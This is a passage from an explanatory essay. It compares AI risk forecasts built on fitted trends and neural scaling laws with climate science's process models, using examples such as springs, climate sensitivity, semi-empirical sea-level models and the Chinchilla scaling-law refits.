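# Scaling laws and trend extrapolation as substitutes for physical process models in AI risk

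## What separates a process model from a fitted trend?

Forecasts about dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) rely mostly on extrapolation. Researchers measure something that has grown steadily, such as the computing power developers use for training, fit a curve to the data and extend it into the future. Climate scientists also project harms that nobody has yet seen at full scale, but they rely largely on models of the physics of the atmosphere and oceans. People disagree about whether extrapolated curves can justify the same confidence in claims about AI catastrophe, such as mass death or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems.

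Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research institute RAND, note that some of the fitted regularities have stayed surprisingly consistent while computing power grew by several orders of magnitude. But they add that extrapolation assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. They want independent researchers to challenge the influential AI forecasting models as hard as others have challenged climate models. Whether the AI models could withstand that depends partly on what kind of model they are.

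### The example of a spring

A process model computes an outcome from its causes and represents each cause so that people can test it separately. A descriptive fit is a curve chosen because it matches past data, without a tested account of why the data follow it. The same object can have both a process model and a descriptive fit.

Suppose a student hangs weights on a steel spring and records how far it stretches. Up to 20 millimeters the points lie on a straight line:

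F = kx

Here F is the force, x is the stretch and k is the stiffness, which the student reads off the slope as 2 newtons per millimeter. This is a good descriptive fit, and it correctly predicts that a stretch of 30 millimeters will take 60 newtons.

An engineer can get the same line without hanging any weights. For a coiled spring, the textbook formula for stiffness is

k = Gd⁴ / (8D³n)

where d is the thickness of the wire, D the diameter of the coils, n the number of coils and G the steel's resistance to shearing, which laboratories measure on plain samples of the metal. A 2-millimeter wire in ten coils 20 millimeters across, with a typical G of 80 gigapascals, gives 2 newtons per millimeter. The engineer also knows the stress at which the steel starts to deform permanently. If that stress is 600 megapascals, the same theory puts the end of the straight line at a stretch of roughly 47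 millimeters. The student's line runs straight through that point and on to 80 millimeters and 160 newtons, a force that this spring will never exert.

The student could not have found the limit by measuring more carefully. A thousand more readings below 20 millimeters would determine k to several decimal places and leave the forecast for 80 millimeters just as wrong. The extra readings reduce uncertainty about the parameter but not what statisticians call structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether the model has the right form. The error bars on a fitted curve usually cover only parameter uncertainty.

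The student's line is still useful close to the measured range, where anyone can rely on it without knowing where it fails. Not knowing this becomes a problem when someone needs an answer from far outside that range.

### The quantities in AI forecasts

AI forecasters use a few measures, including training compute and pretraining loss. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Pretraining loss is a language model's average error in predicting text before any later training; some papers call it log-perplexity. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, training data or training compute. In the usual form, each doubling of the input reduces the error by the same fraction.

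Two other measures describe what finished systems can do. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that it should complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, according to a statistical fit. At that rate, a two-hour horizon means the system has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, is a single score estimated from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Forecasters often plot such measures against calendar date and report a doubling time, which is how long a growing quantity takes to double.

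### Likelihood and confidence

"Confidence" needs a definition before anyone can compare the two fields. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, separates it from probability. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out the rules. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, for which authors use fixed terms. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. An "unlikely" outcome has a probability of at most 33%, a "very unlikely" one at most 10% and an "exceptionally unlikely" one at most 1%. For anything between 33% and 66%, authors write "about as likely as not".

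Confidence is a judgment of how well founded a finding is. It has five levels, from very low to very high, which the guidance warns readers not to interpret as probabilities. For example, anyone can say with very high confidence that a fair coin is about as likely as not to land heads. Somebody who knows nothing about a new drug might also put its chance of working at 50%, but with no basis for the number. The guidance forbids authors to use "about as likely as not" to express that kind of ignorance.

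To reach a confidence level, chapter authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Then they rate the agreement as low, medium or high. These ratings form a grid of nine cells, in which confidence increases as the evidence becomes more robust and agreement rises. The same cell can yield different confidence levels, and authors must explain in the text how they chose theirs. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report those two ratings without a confidence level.

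A single finding can use both scales, likelihood and confidence. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, corrected in *Changes to the underlying scientific-technical assessment* (2021), gives 2 °C to 5 °C as the very likely range for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, with high confidence in the lower bound but only medium confidence in the upper one.

Mastrandrea and colleagues list mechanistic understanding as one type of evidence beside theory, data, models and expert judgment, so their scheme does not reserve high confidence for process models. A fitted trend could also merit high confidence if enough independent lines of evidence agreed. But where scientists know little about the processes that determine a variable, or cannot measure them, Mastrandrea and colleagues advise against assigning any confidence level. They add that experts tend to underestimate structural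 uncertainty. Much of the disagreement about AI forecasts is about which of these two rules applies.

### Five tests

The comparison is easier to make in pieces. These questions apply to any model, whether of a spring, the climate or AI:

1. Do the model's parts rest on principles that people have tested independently?
2. Can its users say in advance where it will stop holding?
3. Does it predict the effect of an intervention?
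4. Has it passed tests on data that nobody used to fit it?
5. Does it reach the outcome of concern?

The philosopher James Woodward's *What Is a Mechanism?* (2002) shows why independent parts matter, using the example of a block sliding down a slope. The block's acceleration is g sin φ − μg cos φ, where g is the strength of gravity, φ is the angle of the slope and μ measures the friction between the two surfaces. Greasing the slope lowers μ but leaves the gravity term unchanged, so someone who knows the new μ can calculate the new acceleration without observing a greased block. Woodward calls a system modular when a change to one part need not disturb the others, and he makes this a condition for calling it a mechanism. Modularity also means that evidence about the parts supports the model of the whole, which is why the engineer's forecast for the spring can draw on every past measurement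 of steel, while the student's draws only on one afternoon with some weights.

In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) calls the range of changes over which a relation keeps holding its "domain of invariance". He illustrates this with an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo (1944). A driver on a flat, dry road could establish a very accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed. That relation might be all anyone needs for driving on that road. Yet in Haavelmo's words it "leaves the whole inner mechanism of a car in complete mystery", and it can fail whenever some working part changes. Woodward adds that hills, headwinds, a different fuel mixture or clean spark plugs would also disrupt it. A mechanic could have listed these conditions beforehand, but a driver who has only the fitted relation learns of each one when the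 relation fails.

The third question is whether the relation is causal or only a correlation. A falling barometer reading is a useful predictor of storms because a drop in air pressure causes both. Woodward points out that if someone fixes the dial in place, the link between the reading and storms disappears. He defines an intervention as a change to one variable that can affect a second variable only through the first. A relation is causal only if it holds under at least some interventions.

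Many AI forecasts plot capability against the date rather than against anything people can control. Such a curve may predict next year's capability very well if current trends continue. But it has no term for chips, money or data, so a government cannot use it to predict what limiting any of them would do. Scaling laws are better suited to this because an experimenter can choose a model's size and training compute, then check whether its error matches the formula's prediction.

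Even a wrong model can easily match past data. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, show this by adding a term to Galileo's law of falling bodies that equals zero only at a few chosen heights. The altered law is right at those heights and wrong at all others, so a researcher who tested it only at the chosen heights would find no errors. One remedy is a hindcast, in which the researcher applies a forecasting method to the data available at some past date and scores it against what followed.

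Process models need this test too. Climate modelers tune their models by adjusting uncertain numbers until the model behaves realistically, and Frisch (2014) says in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning* that this is unavoidable. He asks whether data used for tuning can also count in the model's favor, and describes when a successful prediction counts for more.

The last question is about reach, because a model could do well on all the others and still be about the wrong thing. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that AI forecasts often treat as one: the first system with a given capability, its operational use, and measurable effects on society. The gaps between stages can be long. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity across the sector took two to four decades to respond, though Sarma and colleagues caution that software spreads faster and that history may be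 a poor guide to the delay. A curve of prediction error or task length describes only the first stage, so using it to forecast catastrophe requires a further argument about the later steps.

The IPCC's guidance also recommends rating two findings separately when one depends on the other. A forecaster could then, without contradiction, have high confidence that training compute will grow for two more years and much lower confidence that the growth will end in disaster. The guidance allows for the reverse too, where a cause is uncertain but its effect would almost surely follow if the cause occurred. For example, someone might doubt that very capable AI will arrive soon but think it would be deadly if it did.

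### A difference of degree

No sharp line divides process models from fitted trends. Even the model of the sliding block includes a fitted number, the friction coefficient μ. Woodward observes that μ summarizes many complicated contact forces that fundamental theory still does not explain well; physicists measure it for each pair of surfaces and put the value into the model. Frisch says climate models also contain tuned numbers. Conversely, a fitted trend can later be explained. Robert Hooke published the linear law of springs in 1678 as an observed regularity, and later theory derived it from the properties of the material. Some AI scaling laws already have partial explanations.

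Hitchcock and Woodward replace the old division between laws and accidents with degrees of explanatory power. A relation must hold under some interventions to explain anything, and it explains more as it holds over a wider range of changes. One of their examples is a formula that gives a plant's height as a weighted sum of the water and fertilizer it receives. The formula holds for moderate changes in either, but it fails if the gardener pours on the whole season's water on the last day. A theory of the plant's physiology would cover that case.

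However, Hitchcock and Woodward write that in biology and the social sciences, simple relations drawn directly from data are often more accurate than deeper theories within the domains those relations cover. So a fitted AI trend may well be the best available forecast for the next year or two, better than any causal model someone could build today. But that advantage is limited to the conditions under which the data arose, and a claim about catastrophe usually concerns systems more capable than any in the record, in a world that has had time to react to them.

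## Where does confidence in climate projections come from?

The simplest climate projection is a short calculation of how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed there. Climate scientists call this warming the equilibrium climate sensitivity. Much of their confidence in larger models comes from being able to check the parts of this calculation one at a time.

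### The energy-balance calculation

Earth takes in energy as sunlight and loses it to space as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs part of the outgoing infrared, so after a doubling the planet gains more energy than it loses. Scientists call this initial imbalance the forcing. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, in *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021), put it at 3.93 watts per square meter. The surface then warms, and a warmer surface radiates more, until the planet again loses as much as it gains. In symbols,

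ΔN = ΔF + αΔT

where ΔN is the remaining imbalance, ΔF the forcing and ΔT the warming. The feedback parameter α is the change in the energy balance for each degree of warming. It is negative, because warming increases the loss. Once the balance returns, ΔN is zero and

ΔT = −ΔF / α

The first estimate of α needs only one piece of textbook physics. A surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴, where σ is a physical constant, so one extra degree adds 4σT³. At Earth's average of 288 kelvin (15 °C), this is about 5.4 watts per square meter. The atmosphere keeps about 40% of the surface's radiation from reaching space, which leaves roughly 3.3. Forster and colleagues use a more careful value of 3.22. Dividing 3.93 by 3.22 gives 1.2 °C of warming, without fitting a curve to the temperature record.

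Warming also changes other things that affect the energy balance. These are the feedbacks, and the calculation adds them to α one by one:

| Process | Contribution to α (W/m² per °C) | Very likely range | Warming with this and all earlier rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra radiation from a warmer planet | −3.22 | −3.4 to −3.0 | 1.2 °C |
| Water vapor and the temperature of the upper air | +1.30 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 2.0 °C |
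| Melting snow and ice | +0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 2.5 °C |
| Clouds | +0.42 | −0.10 to 0.94 | 3.4 °C |
| Vegetation and atmospheric chemistry | −0.01 | −0.27 to 0.25 | 3.4 °C |

Scientists can test most of the estimates in the table without waiting for the planet to warm. For example, warmer air holds more water vapor, which is a greenhouse gas, and thermodynamics predicts roughly how fast the vapor increases. The estimated strength of the water vapor feedback alone is 1.85 ± 0.32 from satellite measurements and 1.77 ± 0.20 from climate models. The table's number is lower because it also includes the extra heat radiated away as the upper air in the tropics warms faster than the surface. Being able to test the parts separately is close to the modularity that Woodward requires of a mechanism, though the parts are not perfectly separate. Forster and colleagues add up the uncertainties as if the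 feedbacks were independent, but they say that some of the feedbacks partly offset each other in climate models.

Clouds are the weakest part of the physical estimate. They reflect sunlight, which cools the surface, and trap infrared, which warms it, and the net effect depends on their height, thickness and location. With everything else at its central value, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 2.3 °C if the cloud feedback were at the bottom of its very likely range, and by 6.1 °C if it were at the top. The high end stretches further because the calculation divides by α, and strong feedbacks bring α close to zero. With all the uncertainties included, the process-based estimate has a very likely range of 2.1 °C to 7.7 °C. The physics alone is therefore enough to establish that substantial warming will follow, but not to rule out very high values with much confidence.

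### Narrowing the range

Other kinds of evidence do more to exclude them. One is the warming that has already happened. Between 1850–1900 and 2006–2019 the surface warmed by 1.03 °C, while the forcing grew by 2.20 watts per square meter and the imbalance by 0.59. The same equation then gives

3.93 × 1.03 / (2.20 − 0.59) = 2.5 °C

This comes close to extrapolating a trend, since it assumes that the planet will keep responding as it has so far. Climate scientists have reason to doubt that, because they expect the pattern of warming to change. Recent warming has been strong in places such as the western tropical Pacific, where extra heat escapes to space easily. Later warming is expected to shift toward the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean, where it escapes less easily. When researchers applied the calculation to the simulated history of one climate model, GFDL-CM4.0, they got 1.8 °C,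 but the model eventually warms by 5.0 °C. Correcting for the changing pattern raises the central estimate for the real planet to between 2.7 °C and 3.5 °C, depending on the size of the shift, and makes the upper end much less certain.

Evidence from past climates, including the last ice age, gives central values of 3.3 °C to 3.4 °C for climate sensitivity and suggests that the true figure is likely below 4.5 °C. Researchers also look for a measurable quantity that correlates with sensitivity across many climate models, and then measure it in the real world. They call such a relationship an emergent constraint. Forster and colleagues warn that thousands of statistically significant correlations will arise by chance in a collection of models, so they want a physical reason for any they use.

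If two independent lines of evidence each make a value improbable, together they make it even less probable. The climate scientist Steven Sherwood and colleagues used Bayesian statistics to combine the evidence in 2020. Forster and colleagues report that a statistical combination of this kind puts the 95th percentile close to 5 °C even without emergent constraints. Their own best estimate is 3 °C, with a very likely range of 2 °C to 5 °C. The process-based estimate alone allowed values up to 7.7 °C, so much of the confidence in the final range comes from agreement between methods that could have disagreed.

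### What full climate models add

The short calculation gives only a single figure for the planet's eventual warming. Full climate models divide the atmosphere and oceans into a grid of cells and compute how air, water and heat move between them, so they can also estimate regional changes and the speed of warming. The full warming takes centuries because the deep ocean warms slowly. If carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, it doubles after 70 years, and Forster and colleagues' best estimate of the warming by then is 1.8 °C, compared with 3 °C eventually.

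Many clouds are much smaller than a grid cell, so the model cannot compute them from the motion of the air. Modelers use a parametrization, a formula that estimates the average effect of the clouds in a cell from its temperature, humidity and other conditions. These formulas contain many of the uncertain numbers that modelers tune. Clouds account for about 70% of the spread in climate sensitivity between models. Modelers have used finer grids and better formulas over the decades, but their estimates of climate sensitivity have not converged.

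Tuning also makes agreement between models hard to interpret. Forster and colleagues say that modelers sometimes use past warming to guide development, and that they may retune or discard a version with odd results before anyone outside sees it. Different groups also share code, so ten models that agree may provide far fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence. For clouds, Forster and colleagues rely mainly on other evidence, such as satellite observations, theory and very fine simulations of small regions.

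### The models that ran too hot

The dangers of relying on models alone became clear with those prepared for the Sixth Assessment. Their climate sensitivity was higher on average than that of earlier models, and in some it exceeded 5 °C.

Part of the cause was a correction to the simulated clouds over the Southern Ocean. These clouds contain a lot of liquid water that stays unfrozen below 0 °C, but many older models gave them too much ice. As the simulated planet warmed, the ice turned to droplets, which made the clouds brighter and limited the warming. Modelers adjusted the balance of ice and liquid to match satellite observations, which weakened this effect. Several models became less realistic overall even though their clouds had improved. The high-sensitivity models have generally simulated more warming since the 1970s than has occurred. The few that researchers ran for the last ice age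 or for ancient warm periods also gave results outside the range reconstructed from geological evidence. The old error may have been masking others; Forster and colleagues name two other types of cloud that the models still simulate poorly.

The IPCC responded in its Sixth Assessment by excluding climate models' sensitivities as direct evidence of the real climate's sensitivity, although they had been the main evidence in its assessments up to 2001. To project global temperature, it used emulators, which are much simpler physical models, and calibrated them to the sensitivity and forcing it had assessed from all the evidence. It kept the hot models as examples of unlikely but very damaging outcomes, since it could not rule out a sensitivity above 5 °C.

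This failure occurred in the most detailed process models that climate science had. But other scientists could trace the error to particular clouds and use independent estimates to correct the projections.

### How past projections turned out

Climate modelers have published forecasts for long enough that the early ones can be checked. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examines 14 projections from 11 papers published between 1970 and 1993, plus the main projections from the first three IPCC assessments. It compares each projection with what happened from its publication until 2017, or until its final year if that was earlier. This is a stricter test than a hindcast because the forecasts were published before the data existed, so nobody could have tuned the models to match.

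A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. By that standard, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

A projection can miss because its physics is wrong or because it assumed the wrong emissions. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues also compared warming per unit of forcing, and found that 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The best-known case is the "most plausible" scenario that the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, which overestimated later warming by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than actual forcing, but its warming per unit of forcing was consistent with observations.

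The adjustment is reasonable for judging the physics, but it does not make the original temperature forecast correct. It is also imprecise. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, points out that nobody knows exactly how large the real forcing was, mainly because of uncertainty about aerosols, the fine particles that reflect sunlight and alter clouds.

Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69. Warming was not an obvious forecast in the early 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for several decades. Anyone who extended the recent trend would have missed the warming that followed. The modelers predicted it from the physics of carbon dioxide, although the data then showed little sign of it.

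Some of these projections were accurate partly by luck. Several models from the 1970s exaggerated warming by assuming that the atmosphere adjusts to carbon dioxide at once, when the ocean delays it. They also left out other greenhouse gases, which lowered their projections. In the projection that J. Murray Mitchell published in 1970, these errors offset each other so well that it scored 0.91 for temperature, but only 0.41 for warming per unit of forcing. The test also covers only global average temperature, which is among the easiest quantities for climate models to get right.

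### Emissions scenarios

Climate modelers can't use physics to predict how much coal people will burn, so they make conditional projections of how much the planet will warm if emissions follow a given path. Hansen and colleagues used three paths in 1988, one of them deliberately extreme and another with drastic cuts. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment (2013) used four, called Representative Concentration Pathways, ranging from RCP2.6, with strong cuts, to RCP8.5, with very high emissions.

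Most of the early climate projections that Hausfather and colleagues examined overestimated future carbon dioxide, and some had it rising up to twice as fast as it did. Such errors matter because emissions will affect the amount of warming by the end of this century more than anything else. High confidence in climate physics therefore does not justify high confidence in a projection of the temperature in 2100. Similarly, an AI forecast can be no more certain than its assumption about computing power.

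### What does matching the past prove?

Philosophers of science disagree about how much support a model gains when its output matches observations. Elisabeth Lloyd has argued that such matches can confirm the model itself. Wendy Parker objected in 2009 that everyone already knows climate models are false in some respects, so trying to confirm a whole model makes little sense. In her view, a match can only support the claim that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. A model might be good enough to project global temperature to within half a degree and still be useless for projecting rainfall in Kenya. Someone who uses a past match as evidence therefore has to explain why it bears on their purpose.

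Joel Katzav is more skeptical. He argued in 2014 that assessing climate models can usually show only that a future is a real possibility, and perhaps how remote it is. He therefore thinks the IPCC is wrong to assign confidence to the models' predictions. Christoph Baumberger, Reto Knutti and Gertrude Hirsch Hadorn took a middle position in 2017. They accept that neither matching the data nor agreeing with other models is enough to show a model is adequate for long-term projections, but they also consider how strongly established scientific knowledge supports the model. Even together, the three considerations don't guarantee success, but each gives a reason for confidence.

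Climate modeling offers good evidence that matching the past is not enough. Across models, simulated warming since 1850 has no correlation with sensitivity, partly because many high-sensitivity models also simulate strong aerosol cooling, which offsets the extra warming. Once the aerosols clear, such a model would warm much faster than a low-sensitivity one that had matched the same record. Forster and colleagues describe another study, in which researchers ran several thousand versions of one model with different settings. Under a single emissions scenario, the versions that matched historical warming still projected from 1.4 °C to 3 °C of warming by 2050, relative to the 1961–1990 average.

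Katzav's conclusion seems too strong for global temperature, where scientists have checked most parts of the projection separately and several methods agree. It is more persuasive for outcomes such as ice sheet collapse, where scientists can neither check the parts separately nor rely on agreement between methods.

### How the IPCC graded a fitted sea-level model

For sea level, the IPCC had an unusually direct choice between process models and descriptive fits. In 2007 its Fourth Assessment projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by 2100. According to lecture slides from UCAR, a consortium of American universities, this came with a warning that scientists understood the flow of ice sheets too poorly to give a best estimate or a likely range. From 1961 to 2003 the sea also rose by about 1.8 millimeters a year, but known causes explained only 1.1 millimeters of that. A model that missed about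 40% of the past rise would probably underestimate the future rise too.

Some researchers decided to skip the individual causes. Their semi-empirical models relate sea level directly to global temperature or forcing, using a simple formula that they fit to past records. In an early version by the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf, the sea rises faster the warmer the planet gets:

dH/dt = a(T − T₀)

Here H is sea level, T is global temperature, and T₀ is the temperature at which sea level would not change. Both a and T₀ come from the past record. The formula has some physical basis, since ice should melt and the ocean should warm faster on a warmer planet, but it does not represent any glacier, ice sheet or ocean current.

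*Sea Level Change* (Church, Clark et al., 2013), a chapter of the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, compared semi-empirical models with process-based ones. The process-based projections add up separate estimates of the contributions from the expansion of warming water, melting glaciers, the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, and water that people store on land or pump from the ground. Under RCP8.5, they gave a rise of 45 to 82 centimeters by 2081–2100, relative to 1986–2005. Some semi-empirical projections overlapped with this range, while others had central and upper values about twice as high as the process-based ones.

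The fitted, or semi-empirical, models had passed some respectable tests. Rahmstorf calibrated his model on data from 1880 to 1940 and predicted sea level from 1940 to 2000 to within 2 centimeters. Svetlana Jevrejeva and colleagues used data up to 1950 and predicted about 25% less rise than occurred by 2009. Church and colleagues acknowledged these successes but gave the semi-empirical projections low confidence because scientists had not agreed on their reliability. They gave the process-based projections medium confidence.

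Several weaknesses in the fits help to explain the grade:

- Small changes in the data had large effects. Two versions of one sea-level record differed at all times by less than a standard deviation, but a model calibrated on one projected about 20 centimeters more by 2100 than when calibrated on the other. Another model, tested on 1961–2003, was accurate with one record and 75% too high with a different one.
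- Some past changes in sea level coincided with warming without resulting from it. People pumped groundwater that ended up in the sea, for example, and held water back behind dams. Unless researchers subtract these effects first, the fit treats them as responses to temperature.
- The relationship itself may change. As heat penetrates deeper, the ocean takes it up less efficiently. When Rahmstorf checked his linear rule against a climate model with a three-dimensional ocean, it overestimated the expansion of seawater from 1990 to 2100 by about 30%.

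Sea level rise from melting ice poses the same problem on a larger scale. Expanding water and melting glaciers caused most of the rise in the twentieth century, but the world's glaciers hold only enough ice to raise the sea by about 41 centimeters. The ice sheets hold far more, and parts of the Antarctic sheet rest on ground below sea level that slopes down toward the interior. If the edge of the grounded ice retreats there, it reaches deeper ground and thicker ice. Theory suggests that ice 10% thicker at this edge flows out about 60% faster, which would cause further retreat. Fitting a curve to a century in which this barely happened cannot predict when it might start or how far it would go.

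The process models could not do that in 2013 either. Church and colleagues estimated part of the Antarctic contribution by statistically extrapolating observed trends and using expert judgment, so their process-based total included a descriptive fit. They made some allowance for what the models might be missing by calling the 5–95% range of results, which would ordinarily be 90% probable, only "likely", or at least 66% probable. They also said a collapse in Antarctica could add several tenths of a meter, but that they could not estimate the probability of a collapse.

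Yale Climate Connections' *IPCC's new estimates for increased sea level rise* (2013) reported complaints that the new sea level projections were still too low, largely because the IPCC had discounted the fitted models. Two years later, Clark et al. (2015) wrote that newer ice-sheet results fell mostly within the IPCC's likely range and increased their confidence in it. They had low confidence in another shortcut, asking experts for estimates.

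Researchers continued to use the fitted approach. The review *Evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* lists eight semi-empirical studies from 2016 to 2018. One of them, by Robert Kopp and colleagues, used a much longer record of past sea level and largely eliminated the difference from process-based projections. That agreement makes both methods more credible over the range they share. The upper end of projected sea-level rise remains deeply uncertain, meaning that specialists still have no agreed probability distribution for it.

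Climate scientists now have a similar argument about machine learning, which has been very successful at forecasting the weather. In the RealClimate post *AI/ML climate magic?*, rasmus (2026) warns against relying on machine learning to work out the local effects of climate change. Tomorrow's weather usually resembles something in the training data, but the climate of a much warmer planet may not.

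## What do neural scaling laws predict, and are they explained?

Like the researchers who fitted formulas to past sea levels, AI developers use a fitted formula to predict a language model's performance before training it. They have an advantage over oceanographers because they can check the prediction by training a bigger model.

A language model predicts text by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The pretraining loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A loss of 1.92 is roughly what a model would get if it always split its probability equally among seven tokens, including the correct one.

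### The formula

Most researchers use the version that Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the pretraining loss.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. It measures the model's size.
- D is the number of tokens of text in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. It is above zero because even a perfect predictor could not know exactly what a writer will put next.
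- A and a determine how much loss comes from the model's limited size and how fast that part shrinks as the model grows.
- B and b do the same for limited data.

The three terms follow a standard way of dividing prediction error by its source, but the five constants come from fitting data, not from theory. DeepMind trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, then chose the constants that made the formula best fit their losses.

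Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute, C, has to choose between a larger model and more text. According to the formula, the best model size grows in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)).

### The 2020 and 2022 laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found an exponent of about 0.50, which means increasing both 3.2 times. They used this result to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter.

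Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace much of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers. These make up a larger share of small models than of large ones, so omitting them makes models seem to grow faster than they do. When Pearce and Song simulated the 2022 study using this count and smaller models, they got exponents close to those from the 2020 study.

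*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) describes new training runs that tested the causes one by one. With a setup close to that of 2020, the exponent was about 0.88, the value Kaplan and colleagues had before an adjustment. It fell to 0.70 when the researchers counted the computation in the model's last layer, and to 0.60 when they also corrected the warmup, an opening period of training in which the model learns more slowly. The original warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens regardless of the model's size.

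### A worked example

The 2022 fit had an error of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from colored dots in a published figure and fitted the formula again. They got noticeably different constants:

| | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 fit | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| 2024 replication | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

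One of the 2022 paper's lead authors later explained that the software had stopped searching too early. This also made the error bars far too narrow. The paper gave the exponent for model size as 0.454 to 0.455, but Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) rechecked the estimate and found an interval more than forty times wider and an exponent of about 0.50, so the advice to increase size and data together still stands.

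For Chinchilla, the 2022 constants give

L = 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.921

and the replication gives

L = 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.974

The next table compares the predictions for Chinchilla with those for a much smaller model and for one with 100 times Chinchilla's parameters and data.

| Parameters | Tokens | 2022 fit | 2024 replication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.531 | 2.530 | under 0.001 |
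| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.974 | 0.053 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.750 | 1.848 | 0.098 |

Only the first row is within the range of the models used for the fit, and there the two formulas predict almost the same loss. In the other rows, small differences in loss correspond to very different amounts of compute. Reaching a loss of 1.848 takes 10,000 times Chinchilla's compute under the replication, but only about 13 times under the 2022 fit. The 2022 fit's prediction for the largest model, 1.750, is below the replication's value for E, so if the replication is right, no model of any size could reach it.

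This comparison is a little unfair because one of the fits was faulty. But Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found a similar problem with the standard method. For four published sets of training runs, they looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well as the ones the method had chosen. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the resulting formulas differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in how much compute a given loss would require. Some of this spread was due to imperfect searching, but in an artificial example, two formulas that both came within 1% of the best possible score still differed by a factor of 75.

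These disagreements arise even if the formula has the right form, but the form may also be wrong. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version in which the effects of size and data interact. Its average error was 3.9 times smaller on the runs that used the most compute in one large dataset.

### Predicting larger models

The most useful test is to fit a scaling law to small models and use it to predict larger ones. Results vary a lot. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a scaling law to small models of particle collisions. They then trained five more models, with up to 113 times as much compute as any model in the fit, and the scaling law predicted all five losses to within 1%.

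*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) reports less success with the 2022 data. The formula fit the complete dataset well. When Li and Maddison fitted it only to the runs that used less compute, leaving a fifty-fold gap, it predicted the higher-compute runs noticeably worse, and its errors grew with the gap.

The accuracy of a forecast also depends on the method used. *Meta Models* (2026) covers Delphi, a series of 88 training runs. A standard fit to the smaller runs predicted the losses of seven larger runs, which used up to 333 times the compute, with an average error of 0.149. The Delphi team's own forecast had an error of 0.018.

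Li and Maddison's alternative to the 2022 formula is closer to a process model. It represents training as a series of noisy steps down a simple curved surface, with separate terms for limited model size, unfinished training and random noise. In their experiments, it predicted losses better than the 2022 formula at up to 1,000 times the compute used for fitting. It can also predict the effect of changing the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update), which the 2022 formula has no term for. But researchers still have to fit about seven constants to past runs.

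### The dimension of the data

If researchers could derive the exponents from something they measured separately, they would have better grounds for extrapolating. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) was one of the first attempts to do this. A photograph may contain a million pixels, but realistic photographs vary in far fewer independent ways, such as the lighting or the position of an object. Mathematicians describe such data as lying on a manifold, a smooth surface whose dimension, d, is the number of independent ways the data can vary.

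Sharma and Kaplan assume that a model cuts this surface into about N patches and uses a straight-line approximation within each. The rest is geometry:

1. The width of each patch is proportional to N^(−1/d).
2. Within a patch, a straight line misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to the width squared.
3. The loss grows with the square of that miss, and so with the fourth power of the width.
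4. The avoidable loss is therefore proportional to N^(−4/d).

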